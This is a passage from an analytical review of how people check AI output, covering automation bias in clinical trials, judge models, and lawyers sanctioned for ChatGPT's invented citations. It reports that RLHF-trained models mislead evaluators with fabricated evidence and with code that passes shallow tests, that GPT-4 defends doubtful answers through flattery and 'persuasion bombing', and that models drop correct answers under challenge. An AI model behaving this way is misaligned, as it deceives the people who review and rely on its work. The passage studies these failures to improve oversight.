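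*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supplies that missing comparison. In its simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to significantly below its level without advice. In practice, when a machine reading electrocardiograms wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, according to a study cited in *Black Box Warning*. In 10%, patients received drugs they did not need.

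A trial in Pakistan tested whether this carries over to language models and whether training prevents it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The participants were 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half were given the recommendations unchanged, and half were given a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

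Physicians who saw unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the whole difference in scores came from the three altered cases, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

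The trial suggests that physicians who knew about the danger, and could have ignored the model, still did markedly worse when it was wrong. It does not show that training is useless, as Sánchez points out, because every participant had taken the course. It also does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because the comparison group had correct AI advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk announcement, mistakenly describes the 14-point loss as relative to unassisted physicians.

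Seniority seems to protect people more than general AI training does, although the evidence is thin. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, compared radiology residents at two levels of training. The more senior residents had about a tenth of the juniors' odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 residents took part, so the true ratio could be very different. The direction of the effect matches the mammogram results.

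### When following the machine helps

Automation bias might be acceptable if the advice is usually right. A breast-screening trial in Sweden supports this view. Sánchez reports that, among more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 for the usual two readers, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez calls the most rigorous of its kind, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the form of the output may explain why these results differ from those in image screening. A screening system marks a spot on an image, which the radiologist can then inspect. GPT-4 gives a conclusion in prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning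 as reaching it. The trial did not test this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify.

A generated brief has features of both tasks. A reviewer can easily check whether a citation exists, much like checking a marked spot on an image. But the claim that four real cases together support the argument is a conclusion in prose, and a reviewer who can't readily tell good advice from bad may gain little from a capable model and lose a good deal from its mistakes.

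### What is missing from the page

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong sentences because the text can read smoothly without the missing material. Suppose a model summarises a patient's history and leaves out an allergy. Each sentence in the summary may be true, so a reviewer who checks them one by one against the record will approve them all. To find the omission, she has to start from the record, or from her own list of what the summary should contain, and check the draft against it.

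*For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that when AI systems write notes from consultations, clinically important errors persist in simulations. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what is absent.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They apparently assumed that unmarked regions were safe. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

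People can notice omissions when they know the material. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most comments were favourable, but those that reported inaccuracies mentioned missing or confusing information more often than fabrications. The comments could include only the omissions that the physicians noticed. They also caught an error that didn't make the text less fluent, where "moderate" had been changed to "severe" in the description of a narrowed heart valve.

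Human review of a draft can be very effective in the right conditions. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who dictated a note probably remembers what she meant, so she can check the transcript against evidence that no model produced. A lawyer reading a model's description of a case she has never opened has no such evidence to check it against.

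### Does fluency itself cause the failure?

Spinellis says that fluent output makes faulty code seem more trustworthy than it is. Sánchez finds a similar concern about medical advice plausible, since assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. But Sánchez reports that the studies in the review did not test this directly.

Research on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information, suggests why reviewers might read fluent text as a draft to be improved. People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, so they more readily believe a statement they have met before or one that is simple to read. They can also mistake ease for understanding, as in Spinellis's example of a programmer who finds a change easy to follow and concludes that she understands it.

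Fluency cannot be the whole explanation, because people also follow wrong suggestions that contain no prose. The radiologists saw a category on a scale, the annotators saw a figure from a table, and the clinicians reading electrocardiograms saw a diagnosis a few words long. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

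Wording still affects belief, as the longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed. But length differs from fluency, and the answers shown to human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* differed in plausibility as well as fluency. A direct test would present the same false claims in polished and clumsy prose, give reviewers the same sources, and count how many errors they caught in each version.

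Machine translation suggests that fluency may cause reviewers to miss errors even without persuading them that the text is right. Translators often correct a machine's version, a practice called post-editing. A translation system can render a contract clause in smooth English but drop the word "not". Because the English reads well, it doesn't prompt the translator to check the original, as clumsy English would. Post-editors can still catch such errors because they work with the original beside the translation. A legal memo usually has no single original to compare it with, so its reviewer has to gather the evidence herself.

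Warning readers about polished text might help a little if the polish persuades them. But if it only removes a signal they used to rely on, readers will know from the warning that the signal is gone, but not which sentence is false.

### Training on human approval

Some of the difficulty may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The goal is correct and useful answers, but the people judging have limited time and make mistakes, so a model can also score well by producing wrong answers that they are likely to approve.

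Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They had Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They then trained one version of the model on human judgments of arguments about such passages, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models.

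Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers from before and after training. They had the passage and three minutes. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved 6.0 percentage points more of its answers after the first kind of training and 9.4 points more after the second. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first kind and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second.

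After the first kind of training, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage, which is several thousand words, in three minutes, so the evaluators must have relied on the model's arguments. Those arguments had become more persuasive because the trained model cherry-picked or fabricated evidence and gave consistent reasoning for false conclusions.

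The researchers tried to find these cases with a probe, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a flaw. The probe separated good code from bad almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary approval training.

These were small models, and developers have changed their training methods since, so the experiment gives no estimate for a model that a law firm might use in 2026. It does show that an ordinary training method can raise the false-pass rate without making the model less accurate. Kalai and colleagues' later argument about test scores supports a similar conclusion. Neither mechanism requires a model to intend anything, because a developer who selects for approval will get whatever output wins it.

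### Plausible code that fails

Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with programming tasks, where reviewers have the great advantage of being able to run the program. They used DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a small model for writing code, and ten students who had programmed in Python. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write their own tests and run the program.

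In a pilot, the researchers found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and chose simple inputs. To imitate this, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of a problem's roughly 34 tests. After training, the programs were barely more correct, yet the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false-pass rate rose by 18.3 points.

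The reward was based on only two easy tests, but it resembled human judgment. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the students' correlation with each other, 0.63. It is fair to object that such a reward was bound to produce programs that pass easy tests, and that developers training a coding model would surely use all 34 tests if they had them. For most work outside programming, though, nobody has the full set of tests, and a reviewer's quick impression may be all that a developer can collect.

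After training, the model's programs were harder to read, yet the students passed more of the faulty ones, so fluency can't explain the increase. The programs contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for and gave the right results on the inputs that people tried. Errors got through because they lay outside the reviewers' usual checks, and readability mattered less.

The same pattern would explain many of the court matters in which someone misdescribed a real legal authority. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists will miss an invented holding, just as two simple tests can miss a fault in a program.

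Both kinds of automation error also occur when people review code. Spinellis's example of a commission error is accepting a routine that duplicates something the program already does. A missing test or error handler is an omission. He argues that human programmers err in many different ways, so a colleague who thinks differently has a decent chance of noticing the mistake, whereas generated code looks plausible even where it is wrong. This is an experienced programmer's opinion, offered without measurements, but the students' results are consistent with it.

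### Why rarer errors may be easier to miss

People who search images for targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Fatigue and boredom may contribute, but even an alert, sensible reviewer should behave this way to some extent.

Suppose a reviewer reads each claim and forms an impression of how odd it looks. She cannot look up everything, so she looks up the claims that seem odd enough. As before, p is the share of claims that are false. Let L be the number of times more common a given degree of oddness is among false claims than among true ones. To keep her total costs down, she should look up a claim when

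L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless lookup / cost of missing a false claim)

As p falls, the right-hand side rises, and she should demand more oddness before she acts. For a worked example, assume that missing a false claim costs nine times as much as a needless lookup. Assume also that oddness follows a normal distribution among both true and false claims, and that false claims look odder by two standard deviations on average. That is generous to the reviewer, given how closely fabricated citations resemble real ones. If every lookup settles the matter, 1,000 claims give these results:

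| Share of claims that are false | False claims | Share of them missed | False claims missed | True claims looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 143 |
| 1% | 10 | 58% | 6 | 14 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but when errors are ten times rarer, she misses a much larger share of them because she has good reason to be less suspicious. The finished document is still better with the more accurate model, with 6 false claims instead of 16. But an organisation that found its reviewers caught 84% of an error-prone model's false claims would be badly wrong to expect the same rate after switching to a better model.

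The experiments on doctors can't show how large the effect is for text, or what happens when only one suggestion in a hundred is wrong. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the mammogram test cases after the first ten, 22% of the patient-message drafts and half of the altered set of diagnoses. Error rates that high might have put participants on their guard, in which case reviewers of a more accurate system would miss a larger share of errors. The high rates might also have inflated the losses in some other way.

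A good record also builds trust. According to work that Beck and colleagues review, people rely on a system more, and make more errors with it, when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. People also lose trust quickly after watching an algorithm fail, but they seldom see a failure when errors are rare. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions came before the first wrong one. If errors fell at random at the 1.23% rate of the best GPT-4o release that Liu and colleagues tested, a brief with 40 citations would have a 61% chance of containing no false citations, and a lawyer would check about 80 real citations, on average, before she reached a false one.

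## Asking the model whether it is right

When a citation looks odd, the quickest way to follow it up is to ask the model that wrote it. A lawyer can type "are you sure?", ask for the source, or tell the model to fix any errors, and get a reply within seconds. The reply helps her judge the citation only if the model would answer differently for a real citation than for an invented one.

### What the reviewer gets back

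Asking "are you sure?" adds a doubt to the conversation, and the model continues from there. It may defend a wrong answer with reasons, or it may change a right one. Changing a right answer this way is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human approval, which Wen and colleagues studied, could plausibly encourage both habits, because people may reward well-argued replies and polite concessions.

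Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and the reviewer asks the model about each claim separately. These hypothetical models differ only in how they reply:

| How the model replies | Claims it stands by | False claims among them | Claims it withdraws | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It defends everything | 100 | 10 (10%) | 0 | none |
| It withdraws half of all claims, true or false | 50 | 5 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
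| It withdraws 10% of true claims and 50% of false ones | 86 | 5 (6%) | 14 | 5 (36%) |

If a model confirms every claim when asked, or withdraws half of them regardless of whether they are true, one in ten of the claims it confirms is still false. That is the same error rate as before the reviewer asked. A model whose replies depend partly on whether the claim is true is more useful, but nine of the 14 claims it withdraws are true, so a reviewer who deletes all 14 loses more good citations than bad ones.

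She can't tell from one reply which of these models she has. Her firm could find out by taking claims it has already checked against the sources, asking the model the same question about each, and comparing how often the model stands by the true claims and the false ones. The firm would need to try several phrasings, since a model might keep its answer when asked "are you sure?" but change it when told "I think that's wrong". It would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

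When a reviewer asks for a source, a model without a search tool generates the reference much as it generated the claim. Topaz and colleagues found that such references often match no paper. Asking can still help, because a title or docket number gives the reviewer something to look up.

An instruction to fix the errors implies that there are some, so the model will probably change something. The reviewer can compare the two versions, but this only shows her what changed. A new citation might be fabricated, and the one it replaced might have been real.

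### The consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues, examines what happens when professionals challenge a model's output. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies when consultants questioned its suggestions or pointed out inconsistencies. Walsh summarises the paper for the MIT Sloan School of Management in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

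The replies generally kept the original recommendation and argued harder for it. Walsh describes three stages:

1. GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis in support of its first conclusion. The summary of the researchers' own article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, mentions large volumes of data that the consultants had not requested.
2. If a consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness.
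3. If the questioning continued, the replies drew on a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport with the user.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The apologies are the part most likely to mislead a reviewer, because they look like the start of a correction. GPT-4 could tell a consultant that he was right and still keep its recommendation, and in one apology it also suggested that the user had failed to provide any financial data. To find out whether an objection changed anything, a reviewer has to ignore the tone and compare the conclusions before and after it.

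The researchers advise companies to train staff to recognise these tactics and to check facts outside the chat. They also suggest prompting for neutral, academic replies and using "judge agents", separate language-model systems that criticise another model's output.

### How large the study was, and what it can show

Published accounts differ on the study's size. Walsh refers to 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244 consultants. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, also gives 244 and adds that there were 132 validation attempts.

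The numbers are consistent if 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it a total of 132 times. The prompt count supports this reading, since it averages about 18 prompts each for 244 people but about 60 each for 72, which is a lot for one business case. This is still an inference, and the figure of 132 comes only from the newsletter.

If the inference is right, about seven in ten consultants never challenged the model, and those who did averaged fewer than two attempts each. Few conversations can then have reached the later stages, which require repeated objections, unless the researchers counted a series of objections as one attempt. Long arguments are also a skewed sample, because a consultant who received a satisfactory correction had no reason to object again. The longest conversations would mostly be those in which GPT-4 conceded nothing. According to the newsletter, every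 challenge led to escalation, which would rule out such corrections, but Walsh's claim is weaker.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023. He also doubts that their business case has a correct answer, and notes that a student might reasonably defend their own analysis against a professor's. This second objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 defended wrong answers. It affects the finding that GPT-4 kept its first answer and added arguments for it less, because that finding doesn't depend on which brand was the best investment.

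Downes also argues that a model told to validate its answer responds as people do, which is what its developers designed it to do. This fairly describes some of the exchanges, because many consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a model that supplies more figures has done what they asked. That still leaves a problem for a reviewer who wanted to know whether the recommendation was right and got the best available argument that it was.

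The researchers had chosen a case that GPT-4 could not handle reliably, so the study provides little evidence about how GPT-4 responds when someone challenges a correct answer. A strong defence is weak evidence that an answer is right if GPT-4 defends correct answers harder than wrong ones, and no evidence if it defends both equally hard. Testing this would require equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations.

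The three stages describe GPT-4's text and also don't show how many consultants it persuaded. Better evidence on persuasion comes from newer systems in a different setting. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, even when the experts had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to replying at human speed and length.

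This makes the first stage of the consultants' experience more worrying, since a large amount of supporting data is what Hackenburg and colleagues think makes AI persuasive. But their participants were not checking a document for errors. The experiments show that recent systems argue well, but do not establish how often they argue for false claims.

### What people do in ordinary conversations

Consultants in a study may question a model more than people do when nobody is watching. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 real exchanges, each made up of a model's answer and the user's next message. Some were from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had made public. The rest were from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. Most of the models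 are from 2023 to 2025.

A language model labelled the users' messages as checking, challenging or accepting. A message was checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, with questions such as "What is your source?", challenging if the user disputed the answer or proposed a different one, and accepting if the user simply carried on. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

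Although 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, only 1.33% contained a web address. A small audit found that about a third of the phrases flagged as appeals to authority were false alarms. After adjusting for these, answers that invoked an authority still outnumbered answers with a web address by about 16 to 1.

The gap may have been narrower on the user's screen, because the records may have lost links that users could see. Perplexity is a search product, yet only 0.5% of its answers in these records contain a written web address. Biswas and Lin found that 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no address or other source left in the record.

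The 28.7% measures how often people visibly questioned an answer inside the conversation, not how often they verified one. The records contain no clicks and no browsing outside the chat, so a lawyer who looked up a case in Westlaw, found that it was real and typed "now shorten the second paragraph" would count as accepting the answer. A user who typed "are you sure?" would count as checking it, although he had consulted only the model.

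The labels contain some errors. A human coder agreed with 89% of a sample of checking labels and 92% of challenging labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the labelling model missed.

People who question a model tend to do it repeatedly. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 70.63% of the answers. These conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. This fits the earlier account of drafting, in which people with text to improve turn to editing it. However, this is a raw comparison, and people who want a poem have less reason to ask for sources than people who want a legal brief.

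The wording of an answer was a poor guide to whether the user would question it. Users were somewhat more likely to ask for support, or to object, when the answer included a suggestion to check or a partial refusal. But when Biswas and Lin predicted the user's next move from features of the answer alone, their predictions scored 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions that used the subject, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored better, but still only a modest 0.592.

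### When the model revises its own work

A person may also ask a model to find and repair its own mistakes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that earlier research has usually found that language models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback. A model can redo a sum and find a slip because the question contains everything it needs, but it can't check a docket number it never learned in the same way.

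Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the feedback is unreliable. A system answered a request, a second language model reported faults in the answer, and the system revised it. An ordinary program then counted how many of the request's requirements the answer met. A requirement might be a length limit, for example, which a program can verify exactly.

| What the system received | Requirements met |
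|---|---|
| Nothing yet (its first answer) | 84% |
| An instruction to revise, with no list of faults | 87% |
| Reports from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| An exact list of the requirements it had failed | 90% |

Simply telling the model to revise did no harm here and may have helped slightly. This is limited evidence for self-correction, because the system could compare its text with requirements it already had. A lawyer who asks a model to fit a brief to the court's page limit is in a similar position, but asking it to remove false citations is different unless the model can look them up.

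In a study published in October 2026, a judge that hadn't seen the task made the output much worse, and the loss grew with every round. When the judge criticized text that already met the requirements, the system changed it, which is close to sycophancy under challenge. That judge is an extreme case, but in an exploratory run, a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed constraints did nearly as much damage. On question answering, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source material, and the answers still ended up worse than they began. On an arithmetic test, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

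A human reviewer who hasn't opened the cited judgment is in much the same position as this judging model. She may tell the model that a holding sounds too broad when the court did rule broadly. If the model then narrows its description, she has turned a true claim into a false one and feels more confident about it. Kumar and colleagues tested judging models, not lawyers, so how often this happens with human reviewers is unknown. In either case, though, the revising model receives the criticism as text.

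GPT-4 kept doubtful answers when the consultants asked it to justify them, whereas this system gave up sound answers when given a list of faults. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the form of the objection. If it comes from the form, a reviewer could get a model to defend or retract the same claim by rephrasing her question, and neither response would tell her whether the claim is true.

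Even when given an exact list of its errors, the system improved only from meeting 84% of the requirements to meeting 90%, so more than half of the shortfall remained. A reviewer who tells the model to replace a false citation still has to check the replacement.

The three researchers work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in its private repository before running the experiments. They tested 81 predictions. The results went in the expected direction for 50 of them but met the numerical threshold the researchers had set for only 32. The researchers acknowledge that most of their theory's quantitative predictions failed, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory they use to explain them.

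### What a second model has to see

Walsh recommends using judge agents, which check the output outside the original conversation. This should at least spare the reviewer the escalating arguments, but whether the agents find errors depends on the input the judging model receives.

Information theory gives a limit, known as the data-processing inequality. Let T be whether a claim is true, Y the text that the judge reads and Z its verdict. The mutual information I(T; Z) measures how much the verdict tells us about the truth, and is zero if they are unrelated. If the judge knows nothing about the claim beyond the text, then

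I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; Y)

If a judge relies only on the text Y, its verdict can't carry more information about the truth T than Y does. When a real citation and an invented one look equally plausible, both Y and the verdict carry almost none, however capable the judge. Judging models usually have some relevant information from training, which is why they catch some errors without help. Giving the judge the source S raises the limit to I(T; Y, S), which can be far higher.

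Kumar and colleagues give an example from a collection of answers that people had checked for errors. Someone wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto a home. The system had three passages to work from, but answered that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, which is understandable, since a careful system should admit when it lacks information. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

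The same pattern held in a larger test with three judges. Kumar and colleagues scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. Without the source, the judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7%. With it, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by almost 19 percentage points. An office that pays for a stronger checking model but still shows it only the draft may do better to give a cheaper model the source. Even with the source, the judges' average error rate across faulty and sound items was about one in five.

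A judge needs the right material to check against. When given a plausible document of the same length in place of the actual source, a judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 without any document. On news summaries, access to the original article raised a judge's precision (the share of its complaints that are justified), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and a judge may treat any departure from the reference as a fault. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Whether a legal case exists is such a question, but there may be several fair ways to describe what the court held.

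When the judge saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Checking legal claims might require more context, because a court judgment can state a rule on one page and restrict it on another.

### When the evidence is there and the model misses it

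A model with access to the evidence may not use it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports a test in which two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Alharbi had planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and kept the evidence against each error in the same paper. For instance, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results gave 2.25. Both models are well behind the strongest systems of autumn 2026.

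The models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers, figures and references. Adding that instruction takes little effort and nearly doubled the number of errors found, but the models still missed 78%. In half of the reviews based on text alone, they also invented descriptions of figures they had not received, although the instructions told them to mark figures as impossible to assess.

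Alharbi's reviewers did much worse than the informed judges in Kumar and colleagues' tests, and differences between the models may explain only part of the gap. A reviewer given a whole paper must first notice which two sentences to compare, whereas a judge given a claim and its source only has to compare them. A firm that uses a model to check a brief would probably get better results by submitting each claim separately with the passage that should support it than by uploading everything and asking whether there are any mistakes.

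The two reviewing models differed in some of the errors they missed. With the ordinary prompt and text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the altered numbers and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Neither caught any of the reversed trends. A second model would therefore have helped with altered numbers but not with reversed trends. However, Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them. A human check of 63 of those judgments confirmed 92.1% of them.

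When both checkers are this weak, correlation between their errors adds little risk. Suppose each of two models misses 78% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 61% of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among model judges, 64% will. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from how much each model misses by itself. Correlation matters more when the individual checks are good, because a shared blind spot then accounts for most of what gets through.

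### What a capable second check can do

Some model-based checks work much better. In Demir's test, a second model roughly halved the wrong citations. It was given a passage and a set of possible holdings, so it could compare alternatives. A reviewer who asks a chatbot whether an isolated citation is genuine gives it much less information.

The strongest evidence that these checks can be useful comes from models that search, such as the citation checker that caught nearly all of the fabricated NeurIPS citations. Its success is consistent with the experiments on judges. A model that searches can compare a citation with a database record, which contains information the draft lacks, so its verdict can be much more reliable than one based on rereading the text.

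A simpler program can also do part of this work. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small entailment model, which only tests whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did little better than guessing on summaries, where the wording differs from the source. A brief usually describes a holding in the lawyer's own words, so this kind of checker would be better at checking quotations than at checking whether a case supports an argument.

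Search also brings the risk that the model finds the wrong document. In a question-answering test by Kumar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 44.6% of the time without any source material, 94.8% with all of it, and only 20.4% with irrelevant material. A model that retrieves a different judgment with a similar name may therefore give a worse answer than one that retrieves nothing, and the reviewer will see the mistake only if she checks which judgment it retrieved.

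## What the sanctioned lawyers did to check their filings

When a lawyer files invented citations, the judge often makes them explain in writing, sometimes under oath, how the citations got there. These explanations are among the most detailed public accounts of people checking model output in real work. But the lawyers were trying to avoid or reduce a penalty, and judges disbelieved several of the accounts.

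### The duty behind a signature

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a US federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who keeps relying on a paper after learning that it is wrong can also break the rule.

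Rule 11 doesn't list the steps of a reasonable inquiry, but in *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York required lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid. Lawyers may also use a model, but it can't replace this independent check of every cited case. Judges don't punish lawyers merely for being wrong about the law, so a lawyer who reads a case and misunderstands it has usually met this minimum.

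An order to show cause requires a lawyer to explain why the court should not penalize the conduct described in the order. In *Kattom v. Bondi*, Judge Edwards (2026) issued one to a lawyer who had filed a motion without verifying its accuracy. If the opposing side asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. Without such a request, a judge in New York's federal courts must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith before imposing sanctions.

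A lawyer can act in bad faith without intending to deceive. Judge Castel explains in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) that it is enough for the lawyer to have known a fact was very probably true and avoided confirming it. To decide whether this happened, a judge has to establish what the lawyer knew and did between drafting and filing, so the orders cover that period in detail.

### The search that found nothing

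Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had heard of it but never used it, and he thought it was a kind of search engine.

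Schwartz began by asking ChatGPT to argue the point, and the reply cited no cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings and for more cases. Each of these requests assumed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT responded by describing invented ones. Schwartz quoted from ChatGPT's excerpts in his brief without having the full text of any decision.

He did some checking outside ChatGPT. He told the court that he had confirmed two of the cases on Fastcase. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, an invented decision that the brief cited, and couldn't find it. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before filing the brief in March 2023 or before sending the court purported copies of the cases in April. Castel noted that, either way, the lawyer did not disclose the failed search.

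Schwartz's failed search was an independent check that gave the right answer, but he explained it away. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished, on appeal or hard to access, because he believed ChatGPT could not invent one. A reviewer who is certain of that will blame every failed search on something else, so searching can't show him that a case is fake. Castel did not accept that Schwartz had held this belief for as long as he claimed. By May, Schwartz had also read the opposing lawyers' statement that they couldn't find the cases, and he understood that the court had looked without success.

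Schwartz's best-known check, asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, may have come too late to affect his filings. In an affidavit of May 25, he attached undated screenshots in which he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, another legal database, carried them. The affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before making one of his filings. On June 6, he said instead that he had asked only after the court's first order to show cause in May. By then he suspected that the case was fake, and he said the reply confirmed that ChatGPT was unreliable.

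If the first account is true, Schwartz relied on checking the cases inside ChatGPT, and the check misled him. If the second is true, the false cases were already before the court when he asked, and the reply made him more suspicious. Castel treated the changing accounts as evidence of bad faith. *Mata* is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation suggests for the claim that a model's reassurance leads lawyers to file false citations. It is much better evidence that Schwartz trusted ChatGPT too much, because he admitted that it was the only source of his substantive arguments.

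Reading for plausibility might have helped when the court demanded copies of the cases and the lawyers supplied longer generated excerpts. The *Varghese* text opens with a claim over the death of George Varghese, switches to a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had denied him boarding, and stops without a conclusion. Castel thought reading the opening passages would have shown it to be nonsense. But the lawyers did not have this text when they wrote the brief, and a newer model might have produced a more coherent one.

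Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the firm and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the brief after reading it for flow and grammar. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges credited with writing the invented opinions.

### A correction that nobody read

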